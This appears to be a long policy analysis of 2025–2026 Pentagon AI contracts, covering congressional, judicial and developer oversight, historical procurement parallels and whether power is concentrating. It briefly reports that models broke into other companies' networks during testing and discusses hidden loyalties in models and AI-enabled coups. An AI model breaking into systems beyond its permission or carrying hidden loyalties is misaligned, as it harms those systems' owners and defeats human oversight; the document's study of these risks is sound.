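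Fast commercial buying weakens the government too. Tillipman warns in Washington Technology that it makes it harder for agencies to get audit rights, information about how a model works, and protection against dependence on one supplier. She considers this a more serious failure than companies restricting the government. It also gives suppliers leverage, because an agency that can't inspect a product will struggle to replace it or notice its problems.

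If the Pentagon uses a model in a way that a standard contract forbids, a developer that objects must usually keep working and claim money later. Other transaction agreements fall outside the statute that governs those claims, so a developer working under one has only the remedies it negotiated. Tillipman expects any ruling to come months or years after the disputed use. The developer could cancel the contract, but that would also take the model away from lawful users and would not undo what had already happened. Cancelling might not even stop the government from using the model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

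So a contract limit is only as good as the people who can detect a breach and stop it.

### Congress

In principle, Congress can see more than any other outside body. Its committees can read classified documents, question officials and withhold money. In practice, some members have had to write to the companies for basic facts. In letters that Sen. Warner's office (2026) published in March, six Democratic senators asked suppliers including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI which models they had given the Pentagon, and whether anyone had trained or tested them for bulk surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. They also asked whether a contract could stop a company from telling Congress about unlawful use, and whether engineers with security clearances had any way to warn managers who lacked them. Because they are in the minority, the senators can't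 force anyone to answer.

Congress requires some regular reporting on military AI through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets military policy. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026. One concerns Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials normally review these weapons before development and again before deployment, but the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. The Pentagon must now tell the defense committees about each waiver within 30 days and explain it in an unclassified notice.

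Another provision requires the Pentagon to design a standard method for assessing the AI models it uses by June 2027 and to apply it to its major systems by January 2028. Developers release new frontier models several times a year, so the first assessments could describe models that are no longer in use. A system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users in the department each year, and systems still in research or testing don't count. Basumallik and colleagues note that this may leave out some of the most powerful systems. A strong model reserved for a few dozen senior staff would not count as major, even though someone worried about concentrated power would want Congress to examine such a model first.

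The act also required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials by April 1, 2026 to plan for much more advanced AI. At the end of June there was no public sign that the committee existed. The law didn't require an announcement, so it may well have been meeting. But the deadline is harder for Congress to enforce if it has to ask whether the Pentagon met it.

Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* identified another gap in the 2026 act. Congress limited how far companies could run missile defense as a subscription service, but it did not address subscriptions for surveillance and targeting, where the military licenses Maven from Palantir.

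Lawmakers have proposed firmer rules for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10, and Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes what it would require:

- Human operators must be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and take manual control.
- The system must keep records of the targets it selects and the logic behind each selection.
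- The Pentagon must test these weapons in realistic conditions and log failures and near misses.
- Nobody may use AI or autonomy to make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

The records could matter most for outside checks, because investigators can rarely reconstruct a machine's choice without them. The committee's draft is weaker on surveillance, where Liang found its protections for Americans less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. The draft also does not try to keep the military away from autonomous weapons, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) still see important gaps in the protection of civilians.

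The House bill leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its weapons policy and require procedures for identifying the commander responsible for each use of force. According to Basumallik and colleagues, both chambers' drafts also include measures on competition in AI procurement and on reporting AI incidents within the Pentagon.

None of this was law by mid-November. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on July 22, POGO (2026) reported, while the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version. Senate Democrats blocked the bill over the war in Iran, not AI, CBS News reported in *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). House Republicans also planned to attach a disputed voter identification bill, according to Lee (2026) in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. By September the two chambers were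 preparing to negotiate a joint text. On October 22 the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong AI rules in that text, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). On November 12 Democrats were trying to remove a measure on weapons technology cooperation with Israel, Ioanes (2026) reported in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*.

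Congress usually passes a defense bill, so some of these rules have a fair chance of becoming law. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, interprets both versions of the bill partly as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Senate draft restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives, a small penalty but probably a more effective one than another request for a briefing. A Republican-led committee also accepted autonomous weapons rules based largely on a Democratic bill. This is evidence against the idea that Congress has stopped acting as a check, although a committee vote is only an early step toward a law.

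### Inspectors general and testers

The Pentagon's inspector general investigates waste, fraud and abuse. The office can examine classified programs and subpoena contractors' records, so it could check whether the military's use of a model complies with its contract. The defense secretary can stop an investigation on national security grounds, but must notify Congress.

President Trump weakened the office's independence in January 2025, when he dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the required notice. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. The dismissals give current inspectors reason to be careful. The office still reported in December 2025 that Hegseth had broken Pentagon policy by sending details of planned air strikes over the messaging app Signal. An investigation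 of an AI contract would be slower and more technical than that one, and it would usually begin only after someone suspected a problem.

Operational testing is supposed to find problems earlier. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office Congress created in 1983, checks whether weapons and other major systems work under realistic conditions and reports to both Congress and the secretary of defense. Testers can see how a model fails when an adversary tries to fool it or when tired staff rely on it too much, but they can't tell whether someone will later use a working model against the wrong people.

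Hegseth roughly halved the office's staff in May 2025. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. Congress can reject that cut, and the Senate committee's draft would make the office responsible for testing autonomous weapons. If Congress approved both the cut and the draft, the office would have to do far more testing with a third of its funding.

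The January 2026 AI strategy, in which Hegseth set out the "any lawful use" rule, also changed the internal steps required before a system goes into use. It calls security approvals, testing and contracting procedures "blockers" and creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive them. Hegseth argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The six senators complained that the strategy did not address governance, including proper legal oversight.

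Hegseth had a real problem to solve, because approvals for classified work are slow and a soldier may be worse off waiting for a good tool than using a slightly flawed one. In the 2026 act, Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefits when it sets security rules for AI contractors. Some reviews surely repeat each other, and waiving a redundant one does no harm.

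Before the board existed, a program that wanted to skip a test had to persuade people whose job was testing. Now it can seek a waiver from the board, whose name suggests it will agree and whose members belong to the department that wants the system. Experienced contracting staff might catch a bad waiver, but many have left through retirements, buyouts and layoffs. The harm depends on which steps the board waives. A department can't waive a requirement set by law unless Congress allows it, which is a good reason to put the most important tests in a statute.

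### Courts and public records

Courts can order the government to explain itself under oath and can overrule it. The Anthropic lawsuits produced some of the best public evidence about how Claude runs on classified networks. But courts hear only the disputes that someone brings, and a plaintiff has to show an injury. People will rarely know that an agency has profiled them with AI. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was about to intercept their communications.

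A contract term that only restates the law can still help a little, as Tillipman explains in Washington Technology, because it gives the developer a remedy of its own. OpenAI generally couldn't sue over a stranger's constitutional rights, but its agreement with the Pentagon repeats some of the legal limits on surveillance, so it could claim a breach of contract if the Pentagon violated them.

A developer would need some courage to enforce its contract terms in court. The California ruling for Anthropic strengthened the courts as a check, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon weakened them again. OpenAI might reasonably decide that suing to enforce its terms would do it more harm than the breach. Unless the full appeals court reverses the D.C. Circuit ruling, the contract limits that companies have already won will be harder to enforce.

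Journalists and researchers can request the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act. The act covers documents that agencies hold and does not apply to developers, so requests can reveal the contract terms but seldom how people use a model day to day. Agencies may withhold classified material and trade secrets. A separate law lets the Pentagon withhold, for five years, business plans and technical information that companies submit in confidence for other transaction agreements. The Intercept obtained contracts under the act, but with redactions.

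### The developer's own monitoring

A developer may be able to check use as it happens, which no court or committee can do. OpenAI says that its models for the Pentagon run only in the cloud and that it keeps "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack. The stack includes classifiers, which are programs meant to detect forbidden uses, and OpenAI can update them. The company says the classifiers let it verify independently that nobody has crossed its limits. If that is true, OpenAI has far more control than Anthropic had over Claude on classified networks.

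Tillipman thinks the classifiers may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement, because software can stop a misuse that a contract would only punish. But the agreement lets the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, and outsiders don't know what happens when a classifier blocks a lawful use. If OpenAI can keep the block in place, the Pentagon has accepted from OpenAI the kind of private control it called intolerable from Anthropic. If the Pentagon can have the block removed, the classifiers protect the public only when officials don't object to them.

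The January strategy suggests that the Pentagon expects to win. Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. That seems right, since a model's refusals limit how it can be used at least as much as a contract clause does.

In early March, Altman told OpenAI staff that they didn't get to make operational decisions. He said he hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", but he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted. Such competition limits a developer's monitoring, because OpenAI can insist on its safeguards while its models are clearly better but has much less room to do so once a more obliging company catches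 up.

Monitoring by a developer also risks concentrating power. A company that could see every military prompt would learn a great deal about operations, but it answers to its owners. Its reports would be a more useful check if they went to an inspector general or a congressional committee as well as to its executives.

### Should a company have any say?

Many people who dislike how the Pentagon treated Anthropic still think that elected governments, not companies, should decide what their armed forces may do. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein gives the hypothetical example of Lockheed Martin selling the military an F-35 fighter and then telling the Pentagon which missions it could fly. He also asks readers who distrust the current administration to imagine xAI refusing to let a later one use its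 models for asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He argues that a president of either party should be able to drop xAI in that case.

The fighter comparison is persuasive for individual missions, but less so for general limits that a seller discloses before the sale, because a buyer who rejects them can go elsewhere. Rozenshtein accepts this. He thinks Anthropic should be free to keep its limits and the Pentagon free to find another vendor, but neither should be able to compel the other.

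His larger point is that a preference for democratic control supports legislation by Congress much more than it supports Hegseth's discretion. The Pentagon is the first to interpret the law under an "any lawful use" term, so the term defers to the law less than it seems to. When Michael objected that Anthropic was adding its own rules to those of Congress, he assumed that Congress had made a considered choice about AI, which it hasn't done for most of the contested uses.

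The directive on autonomous weapons is only Pentagon policy, and on June 5 President Trump ordered Hegseth to rewrite it within 90 days. OpenAI's published contract language cites the version dated January 25, 2023, which gives some support to the company's claim that later changes can't loosen its limit on autonomous weapons, but the public can't confirm this without seeing the rest of the contract. If Congress put the same standard into a statute, no defense secretary could rewrite it, and it would also cover Google, xAI and every later supplier.

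Defenders of executive discretion can argue that Congress is slow and that a rigid rule about fast-changing technology could lead to deaths. The stalled defense bill supports the first objection. To address the second, Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting strict rules expire after a year or two unless Congress renews them. Congress might also choose looser rules than Anthropic wanted, since reasonable people disagree about how much automated surveillance is justified and some think autonomous weapons could reduce casualties. But legislators would then have made that decision in public, and voters could remove them for it.

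Rozenshtein argues that only legislation, unlike a developer's refusal, can outlast a change of supplier or president. Legislation would also be compatible with the Pentagon's preferred contract term, "any lawful use," because that term excludes any use Congress forbids.

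## How do these deals compare with earlier and foreign defense procurement?

Congress has authorized military control of industry before. In 1940 it let the government pay for factories that private companies would run, and in 1943 it let the president seize companies when labor disputes threatened war production. These powers went much further than anything the Trump administration has used against an AI developer. They show how far state control can go in a democracy without becoming permanent.

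### Factories the government owned

During the Second World War, officials decided which companies got scarce materials and set prices and wages, as Toh and Mullins recount. *American Workers' Experience with Socialism During the World Wars* (Pencavel, 2025) reports that the state was the dominant buyer in many markets and sometimes the only one. The state also owned factories through the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency that financed more than 2,300 plants, kept the title to them and leased them to private operators. American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories* reports that by the end of the war the agency owned 10 to 12 percent of the country's industrial capacity. Its investments accounted for 96 percent of American synthetic rubber production and 71 percent of aircraft and aircraft engine production.

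Companies could still refuse. In 1940 officials offered Curtiss-Wright, the largest aircraft manufacturer, a loan for the full cost of an engine plant that it would keep after the war. The company declined because military orders might stop and a legal cap on its profits made the terms unattractive. Officials responded with a better-designed offer, and Curtiss-Wright accepted the funding the following year.

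Alcoa had even more leverage, since it had made every pound of raw aluminum in the country since 1888. Officials also relied on it for technical and market information, and Alcoa assured them that it had plenty of capacity. They later calculated that they would be at least 600 million pounds short. Jesse Jones, who ran the agency's parent, then negotiated personally with Alcoa's chairman and let the company build all the new capacity. Less than a tenth of it was ready when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. This is an uncomfortable precedent for the AI developers' advice to the Pentagon, although Alcoa, unlike them, had no established competitor to contradict it.

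Clifford Durr, the lawyer who designed the leasing scheme, resigned after Jones gave Bethlehem Steel generous terms too. He warned that the government must not concede it was "weaker than any of its corporations". Hegseth made a similar complaint about Anthropic, but Durr's remedy was to offer every manufacturer the same terms.

The government did use force in labor disputes. Congress had authorized seizures after some 1,200 strikes, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*. Waxman and Weitzman (2020), in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, count more than four dozen seizures during the war. In April 1944 soldiers carried the head of Montgomery Ward, a huge mail-order retailer, out of his office after he refused to renew a union contract. About 60 percent of Americans told Gallup that the seizure was a mistake, both houses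 of Congress investigated, and the government returned the company in less than two weeks. That December the government took over the company's operations in nine cities and held them until October 1945. Lower courts disagreed about whether this second seizure was legal, and the war ended before the Supreme Court could decide.

Public opinion and Congress restrained the government faster than judges did. Financial oversight was poor, and the Defense Plant Corporation's auditors never established how much the corporation had invested in each plant. But the powers did not last. Congress let the seizure law expire, and when President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without such a law, the Supreme Court ruled against him.

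The war also had a clear end, while the rivalry with China that officials and developers now use to justify military AI may not. A milder power could therefore do more lasting damage if the government claims it for as long as the rivalry continues.

### The chip industry outgrows the military

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. The first chips were expensive and unproven, and IBM decided against using them in its new line of computers, but the government took the risk. NASA chose chips for the Apollo guidance computer in 1962, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II missile. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) gives the sales figures, though the earliest are estimates.

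| Year | Total chip sales ($ million) | Sales to the federal government ($ million) | Government share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37 |

The government had been the industry's only customer, but it gained little lasting control over the companies because other buyers arrived so quickly. Its purchases grew almost 29-fold in six years, while its share of the market fell by nearly two-thirds. Its policy of second-sourcing, in which another company makes the same part, also spread technical knowledge and helped new firms get started.

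Modest government spending can still steer an industry. Noyce estimated in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that an initial government outlay of $2 million had grown into about $100 million of research spending by companies. He co-invented the integrated circuit and was a chip executive, so he knew the business well, but he also had an interest in praising what companies had done with the money.

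By the late 1970s the military was struggling to keep up with commercial chips, and in 1979 it started its own development program. According to Slomovic, Intel and Advanced Micro Devices stayed out, and one reason they gave was that the Pentagon might impose severe security restrictions. The Pentagon went ahead with other companies. Refusing did not exclude the two firms from later government-funded work. In 1988 both belonged to Sematech, a research consortium that received $100 million a year from the government.

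This is how routine procurement should work, and it makes the treatment of Anthropic in February 2026 look very unusual. One important difference is that Intel declined to join a research program, whereas Anthropic was supplying a model that the military already used in operations.

AI developers also start in roughly the position the chipmakers eventually reached, with large commercial sales and a military customer they could do without. The Pentagon can't make such a company comply just by buying less, which may help explain why officials turned to legal threats.

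Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947 without government funding, and told the military only a week before the public announcement because it feared that officials would classify the device. If early disclosure regularly leads to requests like the one the NSA reportedly made about cryptography, other developers will also have a reason to delay telling the government.

### The Pentagon's cloud contract

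In 2019 the Pentagon chose Microsoft as the sole supplier for a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon sued, claiming that it lost the work because of President Trump's hostility to its founder, Jeff Bezos. The Pentagon scrapped the contract and planned to use several suppliers instead (Fortune, 2021). Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share the replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (Copp and O'Brien, 2022). All four were later among the eight companies that signed the classified-network agreements of May 2026.

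The cloud contract had a ceiling of $9 billion, but the Pentagon committed no money when it signed, according to HSToday. Perez reports in *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders* that the Pentagon had placed orders worth more than $3.9 billion within about three years. The $2 million that the Pentagon first committed to each AI developer is therefore a poor guide to what it will eventually spend.

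The contract gave the government little control over the four companies and made some parts of the military very dependent on them. Although the Department of the Navy spread orders across all four, having several companies on a contract doesn't help much if each office can realistically use only one. In 2025, the Naval Sea Systems Command, which builds and maintains ships, gave Microsoft a three-year order without competition. The command justified the order by saying that 15 internal users needed their existing services to continue. Washington Technology's *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk* (2025) reported that the command knew it was risking lock-in, since it would have to rebuild its system to leave Microsoft's cloud.

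A small company could still make the Pentagon defend its choice of contractor before two outside bodies. G2 Ops, which had held the Navy contract, protested to the Government Accountability Office, a congressional agency that hears complaints about contract awards. The office rejected its challenges to orders worth $76 million for Amazon and $65 million for Microsoft, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Orders Withstand G2’s Protests* (2026). G2 Ops then went to the Court of Federal Claims, as Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s Cloud Award Violates Research Program, Suit Says* (2026) reported in May. A rival has less recourse against the AI agreements of 2025, because they are other transaction agreements, and the accountability office generally reviews only whether an agency was entitled to use that type of agreement, not which company it chose.

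The Pentagon seems to have learned something about lock-in. The next cloud contract will be worth up to $21.6 billion over ten years (Edwards, 2026, *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*), and its requirements cover moving data and applications in standard formats. Officials wanted to add suppliers beyond the original four, according to *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (Wakeman, 2026). However, only American companies with enormous commercial clouds can bid, so there may be few newcomers.

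### From 51 contractors to five

In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of the big arms makers to dinner. They told them that the Cold War was over, budgets were falling and most of the companies would not survive. Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. The number of prime contractors eventually fell from 51 to five, according to *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* (Dubach, 2026).

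The government caused this mainly by announcing that it would buy less, and it then came to depend on the companies that survived. Toh and Mullins argue that competition dwindled, costs did not fall, and the military ended up short of equipment. That is a serious procurement failure, but hardly anyone called it a seizure of power, and with good reason. The arms makers gained leverage over prices and schedules, but soldiers still operated the weapons and elected officials still decided when to use them. The companies also depended on the government for business. Dubach calculates that Lockheed Martin now earns 92.5 percent of its revenue from government contracts. Antitrust law also limited how far the companies could merge. In 1998 the Justice Department sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman, and Lockheed abandoned the purchase.

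A shrinking number of suppliers is therefore weak evidence by itself that power is concentrating. Dubach, writing in March 2026, expects AI developers to follow the arms makers, because the first companies onto classified networks will have cleared staff and embedded software that rivals can't easily match. He calls the cost of switching "close to prohibitive". Evidence since then suggests otherwise, as the Pentagon replaced Claude in most of its classified work within about seven months.

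The arms makers merged because their main customer was buying less, but demand for AI is growing fast. If the number of frontier developers falls, the rising cost of training the best models is a more likely cause than Pentagon contracts.

### China's military-civil fusion

China's official policy of "military-civil fusion" is, despite its name, closer to state command than to the fusion reading. It aims to move civilian technology into the armed forces and open the defense market to more companies, but the Communist Party does not share its power with company leaders. Companies also have much less freedom to refuse than in the United States, because a 2017 law obliges every organization to support state intelligence work.

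The Chinese military's procurement records for AI look surprisingly competitive. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related work that the military published in 2023 and 2024. They found 3,789 bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. Among the 338 suppliers that won at least two, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned firms or research institutions.

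State-owned firms won contracts worth $242.9 million, compared with $100.8 million for companies without declared state ownership, and their average contract was more than four times as large. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned firms or research institutions tied to the defense sector. McFaul and colleagues could not see classified purchases and relied on what companies disclosed about their ownership. They think many of the apparently private firms have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

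The Chinese military is trying to attract more such firms. *China's Military AI Wish List*, also from Georgetown University's CSET, found unusually explicit public requests for sensitive technology, including facial and gait recognition and tools for making and detecting deepfakes. CSET thinks the military spelled out its needs so that commercial vendors outside the traditional defense industry could respond.

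The Chinese and American totals are not directly comparable. The Chinese notices that list a price add up to $535.5 million in contracts awarded, for anything from language models to drones. The four American agreements of 2025 have a combined ceiling of $800 million, but the Pentagon initially committed less than $8 million under them.

China has open tenders and many private suppliers, but these aren't enough to keep power dispersed. It lacks the independent courts, opposition legislators and free press that could protect a supplier that refused government demands. In the United States, Anthropic sued the defense secretary and won in one of two courts. iFlytek, the Chinese speech-recognition company whose former subsidiary won 20 of these contracts, seems unlikely to try the same thing. We should therefore worry less about how closely American companies work with the military than about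 any sign that these outside protections are failing.

### France, Germany and Britain

European governments also worry about depending on American companies, which make the strongest Western models. France has responded by buying from Mistral, the leading French developer. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives all the services access to Mistral's models on French infrastructure. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, which would make it harder for the company or a foreign government to cut the ministry off. But Mistral's models have generally trailed the leading American ones in quality.

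Germany's best-known defense AI company, Helsing, makes strike drones and software for combat aircraft, so it resembles Anduril more than OpenAI. Germany's approval process is a more useful comparison. The defense ministry has traditionally needed approval from the budget committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before signing contracts worth more than €25 million. In February 2026 the committee approved initial drone orders from Helsing and a rival, Stark, and limited how far the ministry could expand them without its consent. Legislators can therefore change a deal before it is signed. In the United States, by contrast, Senator Warren was asking for the text of the Pentagon's AI agreements two months after officials had announced them.

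Britain has relied more on American developers. It signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July. These are not legally binding and deal mostly with public services, infrastructure and safety research, although the OpenAI memorandum lists defense and security among possible uses. In September, however, the Ministry of Defence agreed to a £400 million cloud contract with Google.

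State command of these companies is much less plausible in Britain, because the British government has little control over their chips or main markets. The bigger danger is that the companies gain leverage over Britain as its suppliers. The US government adds to this danger because an American developer must obey US export rules, whatever it has promised a British minister.

Secrecy is a problem outside the United States too. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, examined how Ukraine, Britain and the United States are speeding up their purchases. They found it difficult to establish how governments apply their promises about responsible military AI when they buy it. They recommend that governments publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols. This would also help developers know what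 they were agreeing to before a dispute began.

### What is new about AI

**Developers can change AI models after selling them**, as software companies have done with their products for decades. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Aircraft now depend on their makers' software too. The Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35 fighters for about a year from July 2023 because Lockheed Martin had not finished an upgrade.

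Claude on a classified network was less exposed to this than an ordinary office computer, since Anthropic could change it only by supplying a new version. The new difficulty is checking what changed. Engineers who have a program's source code can compare two versions line by line, but nobody can yet read a model's weights that way, so testers have to infer the changes from how the model behaves.

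**A model can also refuse**, but simpler products have done that too. For years, drones from the Chinese company DJI would not take off in certain restricted areas unless the user got them unlocked. A pilot could look up the areas in advance. A language model responds to the wording and apparent purpose of a request, so it may decline a task but accept a slightly different version. This makes it less dependable than the drone, but it also lets a developer try to train it to recognize an unlawful order, which no location lock could do.

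Suppliers have refused military uses before. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to activate his Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. The Pentagon did not treat his company, SpaceX, as a supply chain risk. It bought Starlink service for Ukraine the next year, and SpaceX now supplies Grok for classified networks. Unlike Anthropic, Musk was not defying the Pentagon, since the request came from Ukraine. Still, a supplier had made its own decision about a military operation, which officials later said they could not accept from Anthropic.

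The strongest argument that these deals are new is that **a general model can replace staff in many different jobs**. From the 1940s onward, computers took over some clerical work, such as artillery calculations, payrolls and supply records. But programmers had to write separate software for each task, and people still made most of the judgments, such as which names belonged on a list of suspects. A general model can attempt both the judgment and the paperwork around it. Offices can also get one without having decided to buy it. Goussac and Boulanin point out that AI is usually a component of something else, so a military may acquire it through an upgrade to a system it already owns.

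So far this difference is mostly hypothetical, since most Pentagon staff use AI for routine office work. But if models take over the work of analysts and planners, the contract will help determine whether the models can refuse an illegal order, a question that purchases of trucks, chips and cloud storage never raised.

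## How far should these contracts shift an estimate of power concentration?

Contract terms that determine whether a model can refuse an illegal order will matter most if models eventually do the work of many people. The evidence so far helps with a narrower question: is the US government's relationship with the leading AI developers still routine procurement, or is it moving toward state command, supplier leverage or fusion? Well-informed people defend each answer, and there is some evidence against each.

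### The case for each reading

People who study government contracts make the best case that these deals are routine procurement. Tillipman notes that contractors routinely restrict how agencies use their products. Rozenshtein thinks a developer should be free to keep its limits and the Pentagon free to buy elsewhere, and both eventually did so. The Pentagon visibly committed only tiny sums, and the developers had loosened their rules before anyone threatened them. OpenAI defended its agreement as an ordinary supplier might, by claiming that it offered more safety than a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*.

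This reading doesn't easily explain what officials did after Anthropic refused their terms. Rozenshtein called the threatened supply chain designation a secondary boycott, meaning it would press other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic. Eight of the ten biggest American companies reportedly used Anthropic's products at the time. The government had issued only one exclusion order under the 2018 law, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. A senior official had said the Pentagon would "make sure they pay a price". An angry customer might say the same, but it couldn't use powers meant for foreign adversaries.

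Toh and Mullins make the fullest case for supplier leverage. Toh works at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. They see AI as the latest stage of a shift, under way by the end of the 1970s, in which the government handed more and more technology development to private firms and lost much of its own ability to build and maintain weapons. They want the government to rebuild that expertise despite the cost and inefficiency, while still buying commercial products where that makes sense.

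Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute worries about a different kind of leverage, in which developers tell the Pentagon which dangers to take seriously. She doubts that developers are fit to help design safeguards, because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. Her criticism is fair, but officials still need to hear from developers, because an outside assessor might never have learned of the break-ins.

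The supplier lost, which counts against this reading. Toh and Mullins themselves write that the Pentagon "won the immediate fight". It chose to replace Claude rather than accept two limits. The military does depend heavily on Palantir and the cloud companies, but these companies have used that position to keep its business and have not publicly tried to overrule it.

Pentagon officials defend something close to state command, though they would call it democratic control. Michael concluded from the dispute that the military's rules can't be "in the hands of one private company". The D.C. Circuit majority took this worry seriously, writing of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail, Reuters reported. The same events alarm other people. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and Wilkins's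 *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* described fears that the government would go much further.

The behavior of Anthropic's competitors is some evidence of state command. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (February 19, 2026) reported that a senior official was confident OpenAI and Google would accept "all lawful use" in classified as well as unclassified work, but that people familiar with the matter were much less sure. OpenAI signed eight days later, on the day the government banned Anthropic. Fear may have hurried OpenAI's decision, but any competitor would also have wanted to fill the opening Anthropic left.

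However, the government demanded Claude without the two limits from Anthropic and never got it. Officials had to replace Anthropic instead, which is evidence that they can't command developers.

The theory of fusion is well developed, but few people claim that fusion has already happened. Forethought published its work on AI and coups before the Pentagon made its 2025 awards, so the work explains how a merger could happen but does not assess these contracts. Someone applying it could cite the briefings that developers and officials give each other, the technology executives in Army uniform, and the talk of public ownership. According to Moon, Altman reportedly proposed in July 2026 that leading developers give the government a stake. By October, Trump was considering the idea too. Asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says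 the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

But the administration has been seeking shares in other industries too. In May, for example, it moved toward taking small shares in several quantum computing firms as part of $2 billion in planned funding (FutureSearch, 2026). A stake in OpenAI would therefore be weaker evidence about AI in particular than it first appears, because it would also reflect how this administration likes to do business. The theory also can't easily explain the lawsuits between Anthropic and the government.

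### More suppliers on the same terms

We can also compare the Pentagon's actions with Forethought's advice to governments. Forethought recommended buying military AI from several independent providers, to limit the damage from a hidden loyalty in any one developer's models. It also recommended that contracts divide power between developers and governments, with each side able to veto particularly dangerous projects or deployments.

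The Pentagon has followed the first recommendation fairly well, since the seven agreements that DW reported in May gave it several alternatives to Claude for classified work. But these suppliers are less independent than they look, because their models can reach users through the same contractor's software, and tampering with that software could affect all the models.

The Pentagon's agreements seem to give developers little power to veto uses of their models. All of the first seven permit "lawful operational use", which The Next Web describes as a deliberate replacement for the restrictions Anthropic wanted. OpenAI's control over its safety software may amount to a partial veto, but outsiders can't confirm this. Forethought warned that some steps toward a coup might be legal, so contracts would have to forbid them separately, but a contract that allows every lawful use has no obvious place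 for such a ban.

Forethought hoped that contract limits would last because a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own. The Pentagon never managed to change Anthropic's terms, but it switched suppliers instead. A veto held by only one of several suppliers protects very little, so the two recommendations work against each other unless every supplier insists on the same minimum limits or Congress writes them into law.

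### Which observations tell the readings apart

An observation helps only if the readings disagree about how likely it was. The table ranks the main ones, starting with the most informative.

| Observation | What it favors | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties that reached Anthropic's other business | State command, and strongly against fusion | Courts suspended the broadest ones |
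| Replacement of Claude in about seven months | Against supplier leverage | Anthropic cooperated with the move |
| Conflicting court rulings on the two designations | One against state command, one for it | A rehearing could change the balance |
| Request for a model with "minimal refusal rates" | State command, slightly | OpenAI says it rejected the wording |
| More suppliers for classified networks | Against supplier leverage | They accepted the same broad terms |
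| Looser usage policies in 2024 and 2025 | Very little | Ordinary commercial motives explain them |
| Awards to four developers | Almost nothing | Every reading predicts them |

Government punishment of a developer comes first because only state command clearly predicts it. A government that depended on a developer would hesitate to punish it, and one whose interests had merged with the developer's would have no reason to.

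The request for fewer refusals, which The Intercept (2026) revealed, is weaker evidence because a government that wanted obedience would make it, but so would an office that wanted working software. If OpenAI did reject the wording, its refusal and the larger deal that followed are evidence against the view that the state commands the company.

### A worked example with invented numbers

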